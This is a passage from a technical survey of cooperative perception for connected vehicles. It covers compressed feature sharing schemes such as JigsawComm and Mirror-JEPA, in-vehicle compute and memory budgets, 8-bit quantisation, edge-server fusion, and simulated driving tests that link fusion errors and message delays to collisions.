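Here $\psi$ measures how strongly the features in the patch respond, and a network predicts $g$, the improvement from sending the patch in detail. Both lie between 0 and 1. The full formula also sets a minimum score. Since every patch has the same size, the sender picks the highest-scoring ones that fit. When the link slows down, the sender picks fewer patches, without any retraining.

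| Message on DAIR-V2X | Size | AP@0.5 | AP@0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed map | 6.29 MB | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Codebook for the whole map | 4.61 KB | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Coarse map only | 0.29 KB | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Coarse map and random patches | 1.88 KB | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Coarse map and chosen patches | 1.88 KB | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Yazgan and colleagues don't take the small lead over the uncompressed map as evidence that compression improves detection in general. The coarse layer clearly matters. At a 1 KB limit, removing it and filling the missing areas with zeros cut AP@0.5 from 0.706 to 0.360. When the fusion network was given the locations of the missing areas, the score rose to 0.663.

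They also tested a changing limit on OPV2V, where each collaborator could send 0, 1 or 2 KB in each frame. AP@0.5 was 0.920, compared with 0.955 at a steady 2 KB. They didn't send these messages over a real radio link. Each collaborator chooses its patches alone, so when there are several, they may all send patches of the same car.

### Dividing the work between vehicles

*Assemble the Puzzle* presents JigsawComm, a system that deals with this duplication. Wang and colleagues first posted the paper in November 2025 and later added tests on CooperScene.

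In each frame, every vehicle broadcasts a short list of its most useful cells, each with a 4-bit usefulness score, together with its pose and detected boxes. The vehicles then rank the senders of each cell by the same rule, and a vehicle transmits its codes for a cell only if it ranks first or second there. Receivers can tell from the lists which cells each sender will transmit, so the second message doesn't need to include cell positions. If a vehicle misses another vehicle's list, it may send a duplicate, but it won't skip a cell it should have sent.

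The scores have to reflect what a vehicle adds to the others' data. Wang and colleagues therefore run the trained fusion network with all vehicles, then again with each vehicle left out in turn. The target for vehicle $i$ in a cell is

$$\delta_i = \max_o \left| p_o(\text{all vehicles}) - p_o(\text{all except } i) \right|,$$

where $p_o$ is the detection probability for template box $o$. If another vehicle has an equally good view of the same car, leaving out vehicle $i$ changes little and $\delta_i$ is small. On the road, a small network estimates this value from the vehicle's own data.

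The table shows accuracy on CooperScene with perfect delivery, with delays based on 1.6 Mbps, and with the recorded link rates. Scores are AP@0.5 / AP@0.7, and the ego-only baseline is 0.407 / 0.225.

| Method | Data per vehicle and frame | Perfect link | 1.6 Mbps | Recorded rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2X-ViT | 4,506 KB | 0.707 / 0.389 | 0.410 / 0.223 | 0.450 / 0.260 |
| Where2comm | 4,474 KB | 0.671 / 0.376 | 0.444 / 0.252 | 0.474 / 0.264 |
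| CoSDH | 178 KB | 0.763 / 0.450 | 0.597 / 0.328 | 0.548 / 0.304 |
| CoBEVFlow | 171 KB | 0.727 / 0.489 | 0.666 / 0.405 | 0.579 / 0.353 |
| CodeFilling | 91 KB | 0.748 / 0.454 | 0.628 / 0.357 | 0.590 / 0.329 |
| JigsawComm | 2 KB | 0.798 / 0.487 | 0.798 / 0.487 | 0.745 / 0.443 |

V2X-ViT and Where2comm did slightly better at the recorded rates than at 1.6 Mbps, although the recorded links were slower on average. At the recorded rates, most of their messages never arrived, so the ego vehicle relied on its own sensors. At 1.6 Mbps, the vehicle fused maps that were about 22 s old. CoBEVFlow, which predicts how objects have moved, lost the least of the five large-message methods at 1.6 Mbps.

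Much of JigsawComm's accuracy comes from the boxes that vehicles share. A version that shared only boxes scored 0.733 AP@0.5 and 0.479 AP@0.7 while sending 0.2 KB per vehicle over a perfect link. Adding features raised AP@0.5 by 0.065 but AP@0.7 by only 0.008. On V2X-Real, features did more for precise placement, raising AP@0.7 from 0.473 to 0.544. The learned scores gave a smaller gain over ranking cells by confidence, raising AP@0.7 by up to 0.029 on CooperScene for messages of 1 to 2 KB and making almost no difference on V2X-Real.

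JigsawComm also tolerated lost feature packets. Losing 30% of them lowered AP@0.5 on CooperScene by only 0.006, but this test assumed that the first message, which contains the boxes, always arrived. Without any boxes, the same loss lowered AP@0.5 by 0.097.

### Sending only what has changed

All these methods choose cells by what the street contains now. Yang and colleagues also consider what the receiver already has. They start from CoSDH on CooperScene and treat its messages as eight frames old on arrival. The ego vehicle still uses these late messages as a background, and each collaborator also sends a small stream of updated cells that arrives within the same frame.

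At 1.6 Mbps, a stream arrives in time if it contains less than 11.2% of the bytes of the full messages. Yang and colleagues compared ways of choosing its cells. The change score for cell $k$ is

$$c_k = \frac{1}{C}\,\lVert \mathbf{z}_k - \mathbf{h}_k \rVert_1,$$

the average difference over $C$ channels between the sender's current features $\mathbf{z}_k$ and the features $\mathbf{h}_k$ that the receiver holds. The last column gives the share of the accuracy lost to delay that the stream recovers, measured by AP@0.7 with 3D boxes.

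| Messages | Extra bytes | AP@0.7 (3D) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, without delay | – | 0.238 | 100% |
| Full, eight frames late | – | 0.170 | 0% |
| with random cells | 5.8% | 0.175 | 8.0% |
| with the most confident cells | 3.9% | 0.173 | 3.9% |
| with the most changed cells | 2.5% | 0.218 | 71.3% |
| with the most changed cells | 5.8% | 0.226 | 81.9% |

The confidence stream was somewhat smaller than the largest change stream, but the small change stream used even fewer bytes and recovered far more. Selecting by confidence performs poorly here because the score shows where objects are, whether or not the old map is wrong there. A parked car in plain view gets a high score even though the late message already has it in the right place, so updating it uses bytes and changes nothing. Selecting by change uses the bytes for moving cars and objects that have just come into view.

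Sending more data can also make the result worse. On a separate set of 128 frames from three of the dataset's training scenes, a stream carrying 11.3% of the bytes arrived one frame late and scored 0.054 lower than one carrying 6.1%.

The receiver can't make this choice because it doesn't have the sender's current features. Yang and colleagues tried two rules that use only the receiver's information. At about 3% of the bytes, these rules raised AP@0.7 by 0.019 and 0.011 on the same 128 frames, while choosing by change raised it by 0.090.

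### A copy of the receiver's map

To calculate the change, the sender needs the receiver's current map, which becomes complicated to track as small updates accumulate. In the full protocol, Mirror-JEPA, each sender keeps a copy of the receiver's stored map and applies every update to it by the same rules as the receiver. Given the same messages, arrival times and poses, the two maps must be identical. The test compared them for each link in each frame, and they matched exactly in all 95,446 cases.

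The collaborator sends a full message, or keyframe, only once every ten frames. It arrives eight frames late. In between, the sender compares its current features in each cell with three things the receiver could do without new features:

1. It can hold the stored features, with an error of $d^h$.
2. It can use a prediction, with an error of $d^w$. A small network, which runs on both vehicles, makes the prediction by shifting the stored features along their estimated motion.
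3. It can clear the cell to zero, with an error of $d^0$.

The sender selects the prediction if $d^w < 0.9\min(d^h, d^0)$ and clearing if $d^0 < 0.9\min(d^h, d^w)$. Otherwise the receiver keeps what it already holds. The sender then transmits new features for the cells with the largest remaining errors until it reaches the byte limit. New features for a cell take 12 bytes, while a mark for prediction or clearing takes about one.

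In the previous section's example, the receiver still holds 0.8 in the cell that a car has left, while the sender's current value is 0. Clearing the cell gives exactly the right value, so the sender marks it for clearing and the ghost disappears. If a pedestrian has just stepped into another cell, none of the three options produces the right features, so the sender has to transmit them.

The table compares this protocol with simpler ones. BEV scores use overlap on the ground and 3D scores use overlap in volume. A false detection counts as a ghost here if it lies within 2 m of a place a vehicle left in the past 1.7 s. The table gives data per receiver per frame, with each keyframe spread over ten frames.

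| Protocol | Data | AP@0.5 (BEV) | AP@0.7 (BEV) | AP@0.7 (3D) | Ghosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full messages, no delay | 106 KB | 0.703 | 0.470 | 0.238 | 467 |
| Full messages, eight frames late | 106 KB | 0.544 | 0.342 | 0.170 | 9,899 |
| Late messages and changed cells | 112 KB | 0.669 | 0.446 | 0.226 | 6,086 |
| Keyframes and changed cells, no copy | 15.3 KB | 0.659 | 0.431 | 0.214 | 6,429 |
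| Keyframes with copy, no prediction | 15.3 KB | 0.686 | 0.447 | 0.219 | 559 |
| Full protocol | 15.3 KB | 0.689 | 0.453 | 0.219 | 664 |

The full protocol scored 0.145 higher at AP@0.5 than the late full messages, using a seventh of the data. Most of its lead over the version without a copy comes from the copy and the ability to clear cells. Prediction added little, and almost nothing at AP@0.7 in 3D.

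It also has to stay under the sender's control. In the group of 128 frames, letting the receiver fill in cells with predictions that the sender hadn't checked lowered AP@0.7 by 0.067. The shifted features were better than the stored ones in only 5.1% of the cells examined. These results suggest some caution about the methods that predict motion at the receiver, although Yang and colleagues didn't test those methods.

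The full protocol's lead in 3D AP@0.7 is also less secure than its lead in the other three scores. Compared with keyframes and no copy, it gained 0.025 in one of the two test scenes and nothing in the other. It was clearly ahead in both scenes on the other three scores.

### Known poses and a fixed delay

Yang and colleagues replayed recorded sensor data with a model of the link, so the results depend on several assumptions, including that both vehicles know their exact relative pose in every frame without delay. If the sender and the receiver used different poses, they would shift the stored features differently and their copies would no longer match. An error in the shared pose would also make parked cars appear to move, and the sender would use bytes to correct for this apparent motion.

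The model also fixes the delay of full messages at eight frames, although the messages in the replay average 43.2 KB per collaborator instead of the 59.5 KB that Wu and colleagues report. At the same rate, the smaller messages would arrive about one, three or seven frames late with one, two or three collaborators. The comparison with late full messages is therefore too favourable to the new protocol when there are few collaborators. The model leaves out computing time and competition between keyframes and updates. Keyframes and updates together exceeded the link's 20 KB in 34% of the frames.

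CoSDH's feature compression causes another problem. To decode one cell exactly, the receiver needs the compressed values of the 5 by 5 block of cells around it, but Yang and colleagues counted only the cell's own values. Sending the neighbours too would raise the stream of changed cells from 5.8% to 36% of the full messages, too much to arrive within the frame. The receiver could instead combine the new values with its stored ones before decoding, which would need no extra bytes, but Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

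The protocol also needs a separate copy and separate updates for each receiver, whereas one JigsawComm broadcast serves every receiver in range. The copy stays correct only if the sender knows which messages arrived. Yang and colleagues tested packet loss with the simpler stream of changed cells, which still recovered 62% to 65% of the lost accuracy when 20% of messages didn't arrive. They didn't test packet loss with the keyframe protocols, where a lost update would leave the sender working from a map that the receiver doesn't have.

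## Computing power and memory in the vehicle

Shrinking a message takes computing time. In tests by Yazgan and colleagues on one desktop graphics card, the fusion network CoBEVT took 17 ms per frame with uncompressed maps and 40 ms with their coarse map and detailed patches. The patches save many seconds on a slow radio link but more than double the computing time.

### A budget of 100 ms

At ten frames a second, the ego vehicle has 100 ms to encode its own scan, compress and send its message, unpack those it receives, correct their poses and delays, fuse the feature maps and detect objects. The same computer usually also tracks objects, predicts their movements and plans the route.

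A slower system can still keep up if it works on several frames at once, for example by encoding a new scan while it fuses the previous one. But each result is older by the time it is ready. TraF-Align took about 120 ms in the CoAnchor tests, and a car at 15 m/s travels 1.8 m in that time.

Encoding the ego vehicle's own scan takes the same time with one collaborator or ten, but unpacking, warping and pose correction are repeated for each collaborator. Fusion leaves a single map, so the computation needed for detection does not depend on the number of vehicles. Map size affects nearly every stage. Doubling both the length and width of the covered area quadruples the number of cells, and so does halving the cell width.

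The cost of fusion depends on the rule. For $N$ vehicles and maps of $H \times W$ cells with $C$ channels, taking the maximum requires

$$(N-1)\,HWC$$

comparisons. For four vehicles and the 200 by 200 map with 64 channels, that is 7.7 million. Standard attention first multiplies each cell's features by learned matrices, which takes about

$$(2N+1)\,HWC^2$$

multiplications, or 1.5 billion. V2X-ViT also compares cells within each map. In a window 16 cells wide, every cell is compared with 256 others, which adds about 5 billion multiplications for four maps.

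Measured runtimes only partly follow these counts. *QuantV2X* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 102.4 ms for V2X-ViT, 53.3 ms for F-Cooper, which takes the maximum, and only 47.4 ms for AttFuse, all measured on an RTX 3090, another desktop card. AttFuse's attention has no learned matrices, so it skips the computationally heavy multiplication, and encoding takes up much of the time regardless.

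The rule that needs fewer computing resources can also be more accurate. When Wang and colleagues replaced the maximum in JigsawComm with AttFuse's attention and retrained the receiving side, AP@0.7 on CooperScene fell from 0.436 to 0.378. They explain that attention blends a received cell with the ego vehicle's own features, which are often weak where the cell was worth sending. The comparison somewhat favours the maximum, because the encoder had been trained with it.

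### Runtimes in a car and on a desktop

Wang and colleagues also timed JigsawComm on a Jetson AGX Thor, an NVIDIA computer for vehicles and robots. The table gives milliseconds per frame on CooperScene for three and four participants, with 32-bit and 16-bit numbers.

| Stage | 32-bit | 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding the ego vehicle's scan | 12.3 | 8.8 |
| Choosing which cells to send | 1.8 | 1.8 |
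| Converting features to codes and back | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Fusion | 8.8 | 5.7 |
| Detection and removal of duplicates | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Separate detector for the ego vehicle alone | 15.0 | 9.9 |
| Merging the box lists | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Total | 45.5 | 34.1 |

With both radio messages sent at 1.6 Mbps, JigsawComm produces the fused detections 45 ms after the scan. The two networks that process the ego vehicle's scan, one for cooperation and one for detecting alone, take the longest. The stages that JigsawComm adds take less than 6 ms.

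Correcting poses adds 11.2 ms per collaborator, which brings the computing time to about 45 ms with one collaborator and 68 ms with three. Part of this can run while the features are still in transit.

These times reflect good conditions, as the graphics processor was running no other tasks and ran at its highest clock speed. They are also medians, so some frames took longer. The system has no network for predicting motion. Software optimisation matters too, since a version without the optimised routines took 48 to 75 ms even though it left out the box lists.

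Yazgan and colleagues measured their times on an RTX 4090. They then added 10 ms for every radio transmission:

| Method | Computing | Transmissions | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoBEVT, uncompressed | 17 ms | 1 | 27 ms |
| CoBEVT with a codebook | 21 ms | 1 | 31 ms |
| CoSDH | 35 ms | 2 | 55 ms |
| Coarse map and patches | 40 ms | 1 | 50 ms |

The flat 10 ms is reasonable for messages of a few kilobytes, but not for the uncompressed 6.29 MB map, which would take 31 s to send at 1.6 Mbps.

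Testing on a desktop card makes methods that save radio time by computing more look better than they would in a vehicle. The RTX 4090 can draw about 450 W and read its memory at about 1,000 GB/s, compared with at most 130 W and 273 GB/s for the Thor. If a vehicle's computer took three times as long as the desktop card, CoSDH would need 125 ms and the coarse map with patches, which is faster with the desktop card, would need 130 ms. Both would exceed the 100 ms between frames.

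### Memory for past maps

Methods that predict motion from past feature maps have to store them. Ten frames from four vehicles, at 10.24 MB per map, take up

$$10 \times 4 \times 10.24 \text{ MB} \approx 410 \text{ MB}.$$

Storing four frames per vehicle, as EgoRefine does, takes 164 MB. CATNet stores merged maps, so ten frames take 102 MB regardless of how many vehicles contribute.

*Joint Quantization and Dynamic Partitioning for Context-Aware Edge Vision Transformers* (2026) uses test boards from NVIDIA's Jetson Orin family with 8, 16 and 32 GB of memory. The 410 MB would fill about 5% of the smallest board's memory. That is manageable on its own, but the operating system, the camera images and all the other networks need space as well.

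Model weights add a similar amount to the memory needed. HM-ViT's 83 million retrained parameters alone take 332 MB at 4 bytes each. Converters for other makers' networks are small, at about 1 MB per type with STAMP. With Mirror-JEPA, a sender that keeps copies of 20 receivers' maps would need 205 MB, at 10.24 MB per map.

Residual codebooks need little memory. The one in *MirrorComm* (2026) has four stages. If each stage has 64 entries, the vehicle stores 256 patterns but can express $64^4$, or almost 17 million, combinations. At 64 channels per pattern and 4 bytes per channel, the 256 patterns would take 66 KB, while a single list of all the combinations would take 4.3 GB.

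Storing objects instead of maps saves far more memory. *FFBL-Coop* (2026) keeps a bank of objects, storing each one's position, motion, confidence score, track number and the index of a codebook entry that represents its features. The ego vehicle projects received objects forward in time, assuming constant velocity. At 50 bytes per object, a generous estimate, 100 objects take 5 KB, about 1/2000 of the size of one map. But storing only objects loses faint evidence, as late fusion does.

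One compromise is to store one full map and only the changed cells of the others. If 5% of cells change from frame to frame, ten frames from one vehicle take about 15 MB instead of 102 MB. This suits a roadside unit because its background stays in the same cells. In a moving car's map, even parked vehicles shift from cell to cell, so the software must first place every map on a grid fixed to the ground.

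Logs for investigating faults can become much larger than the working memory. Recording four uncompressed maps ten times a second produces 410 MB per second, or about 1.5 TB per hour. The same number of 2 KB messages produces less than 300 MB per hour. It therefore makes sense to log messages as they arrive, together with the ego vehicle's own data, poses, arrival times and software versions, and to rebuild the maps later.

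### Calculating with 8-bit numbers

Networks normally store each weight and each feature as a 32-bit number. Quantisation replaces these with small integers. For $b$ bits, the software divides the range of values into steps of size

$$s = \frac{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}{2^b - 1}$$

and rounds each value to the nearest step. If a channel ranges from 0 to 5.1, the step is 0.02 with 8 bits and 0.34 with 4 bits. A single outlier of 51 would stretch the 8-bit step to 0.2 and blur all the ordinary values. Cooperation makes the range harder to set, because different sensors and networks produce different ranges, and misaligned maps produce further unusual values.

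Zhao and colleagues quantise a finished network without retraining all of it. They run 0.5% of the training data through the original and the low-precision version, and adjust the quantisation steps and the rounding one block of the network at a time. For the fusion module, they also penalise differences between the two versions' fused maps and final boxes. When they added pose errors, accuracy dropped sharply without this penalty but stayed close to the original network's with it.

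The table shows AP@0.5 on DAIR-V2X for one participant with lidar and one with a camera. Pyramid Fusion is the multi-resolution method from HEAL. The last column uses 4-bit weights and 8-bit features.

| Fusion method | 32-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid Fusion | 0.682 | 0.678 | 0.667 |
| AttFuse | 0.631 | 0.619 | 0.608 |
| F-Cooper | 0.560 | 0.554 | 0.495 |
| Where2comm | 0.537 | 0.518 | 0.515 |
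| V2X-ViT | 0.495 | 0.110 | 0.088 |

Most methods lost little with 8 bits, but V2X-ViT became almost useless. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its window attention and normalisation layers, which are sensitive to rounding. In *FQ-PETR*, Yu, Shu and colleagues also report severe losses when they apply existing quantisation methods to single-vehicle camera detectors that use attention.

On the RTX 3090, Pyramid Fusion took 59.5 ms with 32-bit numbers, 43.5 ms with 16-bit and 27.1 ms with 8-bit. In a separate measurement, the energy per frame fell from 7.0 to 2.4 joules. At ten frames a second, that is a drop from 70 W to 24 W.

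Using 8 bits for each number in a message would only shrink the 10.24 MB map to 2.56 MB, which still takes 13 s to send at 1.6 Mbps. QuantV2X therefore sends codebook entries, which reduces its messages from 8.6 MB to 0.03 MB. According to its project page, QuantV2X is 3.2 times faster overall, with speed-ups of 1.6 times for each vehicle's own processing, 5.3 times for communication and 2.5 times for fusion.

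Smaller messages account for most of QuantV2X's gain in accuracy. In a test on V2X-Real with simulated delays, the 32-bit system scored 0.348 mAP@0.5 with uncompressed feature maps and 0.380 with maps compressed 16 times. QuantV2X scored 0.422. CodeFilling, which sends equally small codebook messages but computes with 32-bit numbers, scored 0.408. The test assumed a 27 Mbps link, and message size would probably account for more of the gain on a slower one.

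An 8-bit network isn't faster on every processor. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) ran the same image classifier on several processors. The 8-bit version was 2.1 times as fast as the 32-bit one on the CPU of a Jetson AGX Orin, but 1.8 times slower on a desktop Core i9. The Jetson's CPU has an instruction for multiplying and adding 8-bit numbers quickly, and that Core i9 doesn't. In *Do Inference Optimisations Survive the Closed Loop?* (2026), the 16-bit version of a robot controller ran faster on a Jetson than any version with 8-bit or 4-bit parts. Those versions saved memory, but the software had to convert the small numbers back before using them.

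The results can also differ between processors. With 32-bit numbers, every pair of processors that Shin compared agreed on all 1,000 images. With 8-bit numbers and identical step sizes, pairs with different integer routines disagreed on 35 to 42 images, although their overall accuracy was the same. A Qualcomm accelerator ignored the supplied step sizes, and accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.005 without an error message.

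Such differences could cause trouble when vehicles cooperate. Mirror-JEPA requires the sender's copy and the receiver's map to be identical, but two different chips may not produce identical results with 8-bit calculations. Engineers who replay a log on an office computer may also get different detections from the ones the car acted on.

### Fusing on a server

Vehicles can instead send their data to a roadside or edge server, a computer close to the road that is connected by radio. The server fuses the data once and sends the results back. If six vehicles each fuse the data themselves, they unpack and warp 30 received maps in total, while a server handles only six.

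Each car still needs its own detector in case the connection fails. That detector takes 9.9 of the 34.1 ms in the 16-bit Thor measurements, so a server could save each car at most 24 ms of computing time.

A server normally waits for all the uploads to finish before it starts computing. *Uplink-Completion-Triggered Edge-GPU Inference for Multi-Agent Cooperative Perception* (Xu, Du and colleagues, August 2026) describes a server that starts encoding each vehicle's data as soon as that upload has arrived, though the fusion step still waits for all of them. The test had six participants, each uploading about 63 KB of lidar data, which a PointPillars network encoded on the server. It used a real laptop graphics chip, but the radio link was simulated.

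| Radio load | Start after all uploads | Start after each upload |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 259 ms | 208 ms |
| Normal | 459 ms | 409 ms |
| High | 801 ms | 695 ms |

These are median times from the start of the upload to the finished detections. In a separate check on 100 frames from OPV2V, both procedures produced identical boxes and scores, because they differ only in the order of the work.

The six encoders together took about 56 ms, which roughly matches the saving at low and normal load. The larger saving at high load must partly have another cause. Xu and colleagues mention variations in the operating system and in the chip's power-saving states. Fusion and the detection head took 17 ms, while turning their output into final boxes took almost 80 ms. On the Thor, where the graphics processor removes duplicate boxes, the detection head and this last step together took about 4 ms.

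Even with the earlier start, the delay at normal load was 409 ms, not including the time to send the results back. A car at 15 m/s travels 6.1 m in that time. Only 30% of the test runs met the 400 ms deadline, compared with none when the server waited for all the uploads. JigsawComm's 45 ms is much shorter mainly because its messages are about 30 times smaller, so the comparison is weak evidence about where fusion should take place.

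The server also makes every vehicle dependent on the slowest upload. In the published design, fusion doesn't start until all six uploads have arrived, and if one is still missing at the 900 ms time limit, no vehicle gets a result for that frame. A server could fuse whatever has arrived by a fixed time, but Xu and colleagues deliberately left the inputs unchanged and didn't test this.

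## What fusion errors do to driving

Average precision pools all objects, so missing a car at a crossing lowers the score as much as missing one in a fenced car park.

Even a detection that counts as correct can cause a crash. Suppose a stopped car sticks out 0.4 m into the ego vehicle's lane, and an error shifts its box 0.5 m sideways, out of the lane. For a car 1.8 m wide, the IoU is still 0.57, so the box counts as correct at AP@0.5. But the lane now appears clear in the data used by the planner, the software that chooses the path and speed. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), position errors of at most 0.5 m delayed braking in four of ten simulated runs. The researchers chose those errors to do harm, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary errors would delay braking.

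AP also ignores when a detection comes. A pedestrian in view for three seconds appears in 30 frames, and missing the first three barely changes the score. At 14 m/s, however, those 0.3 s amount to 4.2 m. If a car braking at 6 m/s² would otherwise have stopped just short of the pedestrian, it now arrives at

$$v = \sqrt{2 \cdot 6 \cdot 4.2} \approx 7.1 \text{ m/s},$$

or about 26 km/h.

Researchers therefore also run closed-loop tests, in which a car drives using the detections and its movements determine what its sensors pick up next. Guo and colleagues tested four cooperative systems this way and classified the perception errors that preceded collisions and other violations.

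### Six error patterns

Their classification compares the true boxes, those from the ego vehicle alone and those from the cooperative system, using an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Error after cooperation | Misleading: the ego vehicle alone was right | Miscorrected: the ego vehicle alone was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | The ego vehicle detected the object, but no cooperative box overlaps it | The ego vehicle failed to detect the object correctly, and no cooperative box overlaps it |
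| Misplaced box | The ego vehicle detected the object, but a cooperative box overlaps it with an IoU of 0.5 or less | The ego vehicle failed to detect the object correctly, and a cooperative box overlaps it with an IoU of 0.5 or less |
| False object | A cooperative box appears where there is neither a real object nor an ego box | A cooperative box overlaps a false box from the ego vehicle |

The definition of a misplaced box, taken literally, also covers a car with one accurate box and one poor duplicate, so some of the errors in this category may be harmless to a planner.

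In the offline tests that compared sensor types on OPV2V, misplaced boxes were more than twice as common as missed objects. In most set-ups, cooperation more often failed to correct an error than made a correct detection wrong. The number of new errors varied with the fusion method. With lidar, F-Cooper misplaced about one object per frame that the ego vehicle alone had placed correctly, while V2X-ViT almost never did.

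Guo and colleagues also counted errors on V2XSet at distances of 0–30 m, 30–50 m and 50–100 m from the ego vehicle. The number rose with distance, whether the collaborator was a vehicle or a roadside unit. Sparser lidar points would explain this, but the farthest band also covers the largest area, so it may simply contain more objects.

### Simulated drives with late and misplaced data

The driving tests used early fusion, late fusion, F-Cooper and V2X-ViT with a planner in the CARLA simulator. Of 32 initial routes through one simulated town, the tests included only those that the car completed without a violation when it had perfect perception. All the published collision rates are multiples of 1/19, which implies that 19 routes remained.

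The collaborators were roadside units. A new one appeared every five seconds, 12 m ahead of the ego vehicle on the right-hand side of the road, so the vehicle always had a unit nearby, which would be true on few real roads.

One set of runs delayed the messages by 500 to 1,000 ms. Another shifted the collaborator's position by up to 0.6 m along each axis and its heading by up to 0.6°. Because 0.6 m and 0.6° are maximums here, the pose errors are milder than the (0.6 m, 0.6°) noise in most detection tests.

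The driving score for a route is

$$\text{DS} = R \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j},$$

where $R$ is the percentage of the route completed, $n_j$ the number of violations of type $j$ and $p_j$ the penalty factor for that type. With a factor of 0.6, for example, a car that completes 80% of its route and has one collision scores 48. Each entry below gives the driving score and, in brackets, the percentage of routes with a collision.

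| System | No added error | Delay | Pose error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 77.1 (26.3) | 72.9 (31.6) | 64.2 (42.1) |
| Late fusion | 78.9 (26.3) | 71.2 (36.8) | 74.3 (31.6) |
| F-Cooper | 75.9 (31.6) | 71.2 (31.6) | 62.5 (42.1) |
| V2X-ViT | 81.0 (26.3) | 65.1 (42.1) | 77.2 (26.3) |
| Ego vehicle alone | 69.1 (36.8) | 69.1 (36.8) | 69.1 (36.8) |

Without added errors, every cooperative system drove better than the ego vehicle alone. V2X-ViT scored lower than the ego vehicle alone when messages were delayed, and F-Cooper and early fusion did so when there were pose errors. Only late fusion scored higher than the ego vehicle alone under both delay and pose errors, though with delayed messages it had just as many collisions.

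V2X-ViT scored best without added errors and with pose errors, but worst with delay, so a ranking from ideal conditions is a poor guide to which system to install.

The absolute differences in collisions are small. V2X-ViT collided on five routes without added errors and on eight with delay, a difference that chance could easily produce. The pattern across all four systems is more convincing, with delay and pose error each raising the collision rate by an average of 7.9 percentage points, or one and a half routes out of 19.

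The systems ranked differently on detection than on driving. In the runs without added errors, late fusion had a higher AP than V2X-ViT, both on routes with violations (0.51 against 0.47) and on routes without them (0.61 against 0.54). V2X-ViT still had the higher driving score.

### Which errors come before a violation

For each drive, Guo and colleagues counted the errors of each pattern in the last ten seconds and noted whether the car committed a violation (a collision, leaving the road or failing to complete the route). Without added errors, AP was on average 15.4% lower on drives with a violation. Errors also became more frequent as the violation approached, especially missed and misplaced objects that the ego vehicle also got wrong on its own.

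To separate the patterns, they fitted a logistic regression,

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{6} \beta_k n_k,$$

where $P$ is the probability of a violation and $n_k$ the number of errors of pattern $k$. The odds ratio $e^{\beta_k}$ is the factor by which one more error of that pattern multiplies the odds of a violation, if the other counts stay the same.

With pose errors, the only pattern with a statistically significant effect was misplacing an object that the ego vehicle had placed correctly on its own. Each such error multiplied the odds of a violation by 1.169, which would raise a probability of one in three to about 37%. With delay, the odds ratio was 1.137 for the same pattern, 1.015 for missed objects that the ego vehicle had also failed to detect, and 1.037 for uncorrected false objects.

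Missed objects were far more common, however. With pose errors, drives with a violation averaged 68 to 121 uncorrected misses, depending on the system, but only 3 to 15 correct detections that cooperation had displaced. Objects that the ego vehicle detects on its own tend to be close and in plain view, where a wrong position is more likely to affect the next manoeuvre. Many of the missed objects may have been too far away to matter. This would explain why each displaced detection had a stronger link to violations than each miss.

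The regression uses only 76 drives per condition, from four systems on 19 routes, and these aren't independent because every system drove the same routes. Guo and colleagues tested six patterns in each of three conditions and treated p-values below 0.05 as significant. The five significant results had p-values between 0.014 and 0.047. A standard correction for testing six patterns at once would require p-values below 0.0083, which none of the five meets.

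The association also does not show that the errors caused the violations. A crowded junction produces more perception errors and more chances to collide. The time windows differ too, since the last ten seconds before a crash are likely to be in difficult traffic, while the last ten seconds of a successful drive are just the end of the route. All the results come from one simulator and one driving system. A more cautious planner might have avoided some of the collisions, and a more timid one might have completed fewer routes.

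### Two collisions

Two of the simulated collisions show more directly how an error can lead to a crash. In one, a car approaches an intersection from far away and crosses the ego vehicle's path. The cooperative system detects the car when messages arrive on time, and the ego vehicle slows down. When messages are delayed, the system misses the car, as the ego vehicle does alone, so the ego vehicle doesn't slow down and the two collide.

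In the other, a pedestrian steps into the road from a hidden spot. With correct poses, the system detects the pedestrian early and the ego vehicle stops. With a pose error, it puts the pedestrian in the wrong place, and the ego vehicle brakes too late.

Guo and colleagues classify the second error as misleading. By their definition, the ego vehicle's own sensors must have placed the pedestrian correctly by then, so the received data corrupted a correct detection that could have made the car brake. Falling back on the ego vehicle's own detections wherever it has a clear view might have prevented this collision, but it wouldn't have helped with the crossing car, which the ego vehicle had not detected.

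### How late is too late

The delays in these tests were too long to show where the danger begins. In *Scalable Edge-assisted Fusion and Path Prediction for Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, Landle, Isenberg and colleagues (2026) looked for that point in a simulated left turn. The ego vehicle approaches at up to 50 km/h, and a car without a radio crosses its path at 13 m/s. A run succeeds if the ego vehicle avoids a collision, doesn't brake for a false object and keeps at least 60% of its target speed.

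In the first test, the planner received perfect detections, and only their age varied. Nearly every run succeeded with data up to 280 ms old, about half succeeded at 320 ms, and none succeeded above 380 ms. In 320 ms, the crossing car travels 4.2 m. The limit depends on speed, and Landle and colleagues estimate that a car at 28 m/s would need data no older than about 143 ms.

This drop is much steeper than the one Guo and colleagues measured with longer delays. In their tests, the ego vehicle avoided collisions on 12 of the 19 routes even without messages, so many of the drives didn't depend on them. Landle and colleagues built the same dangerous conflict into every run.

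They then replaced the perfect detections with a real processing chain. A roadside server fuses feature maps from a roadside unit and nearby cars, then sends every connected car the same list of tracked objects and predicted paths. They ran each set-up ten times. With four connected cars and parked vehicles blocking the view, every run succeeded when the server fused all the feature maps, compared with 40% of runs under late fusion. With twelve connected cars, fusing all the feature maps took so long that the data were about 350 ms old, and 10% of runs succeeded. When the server used only the cars that added most to the roadside unit's view, the data were 120 to 150 ms old and 90% of runs succeeded.

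With twelve cars, fusing everything failed in 80% of runs, even when nothing blocked the ego vehicle's view. More collaborators can therefore make driving worse, even though each sends useful data.

The comparison with late fusion is less clear. The late-fusion system used YOLOv5, an image detector, while the feature maps came from lidar, so some of late fusion's failures may be due to the sensor or the detector. Ten runs is also a small sample, and even ten successes would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 26%.

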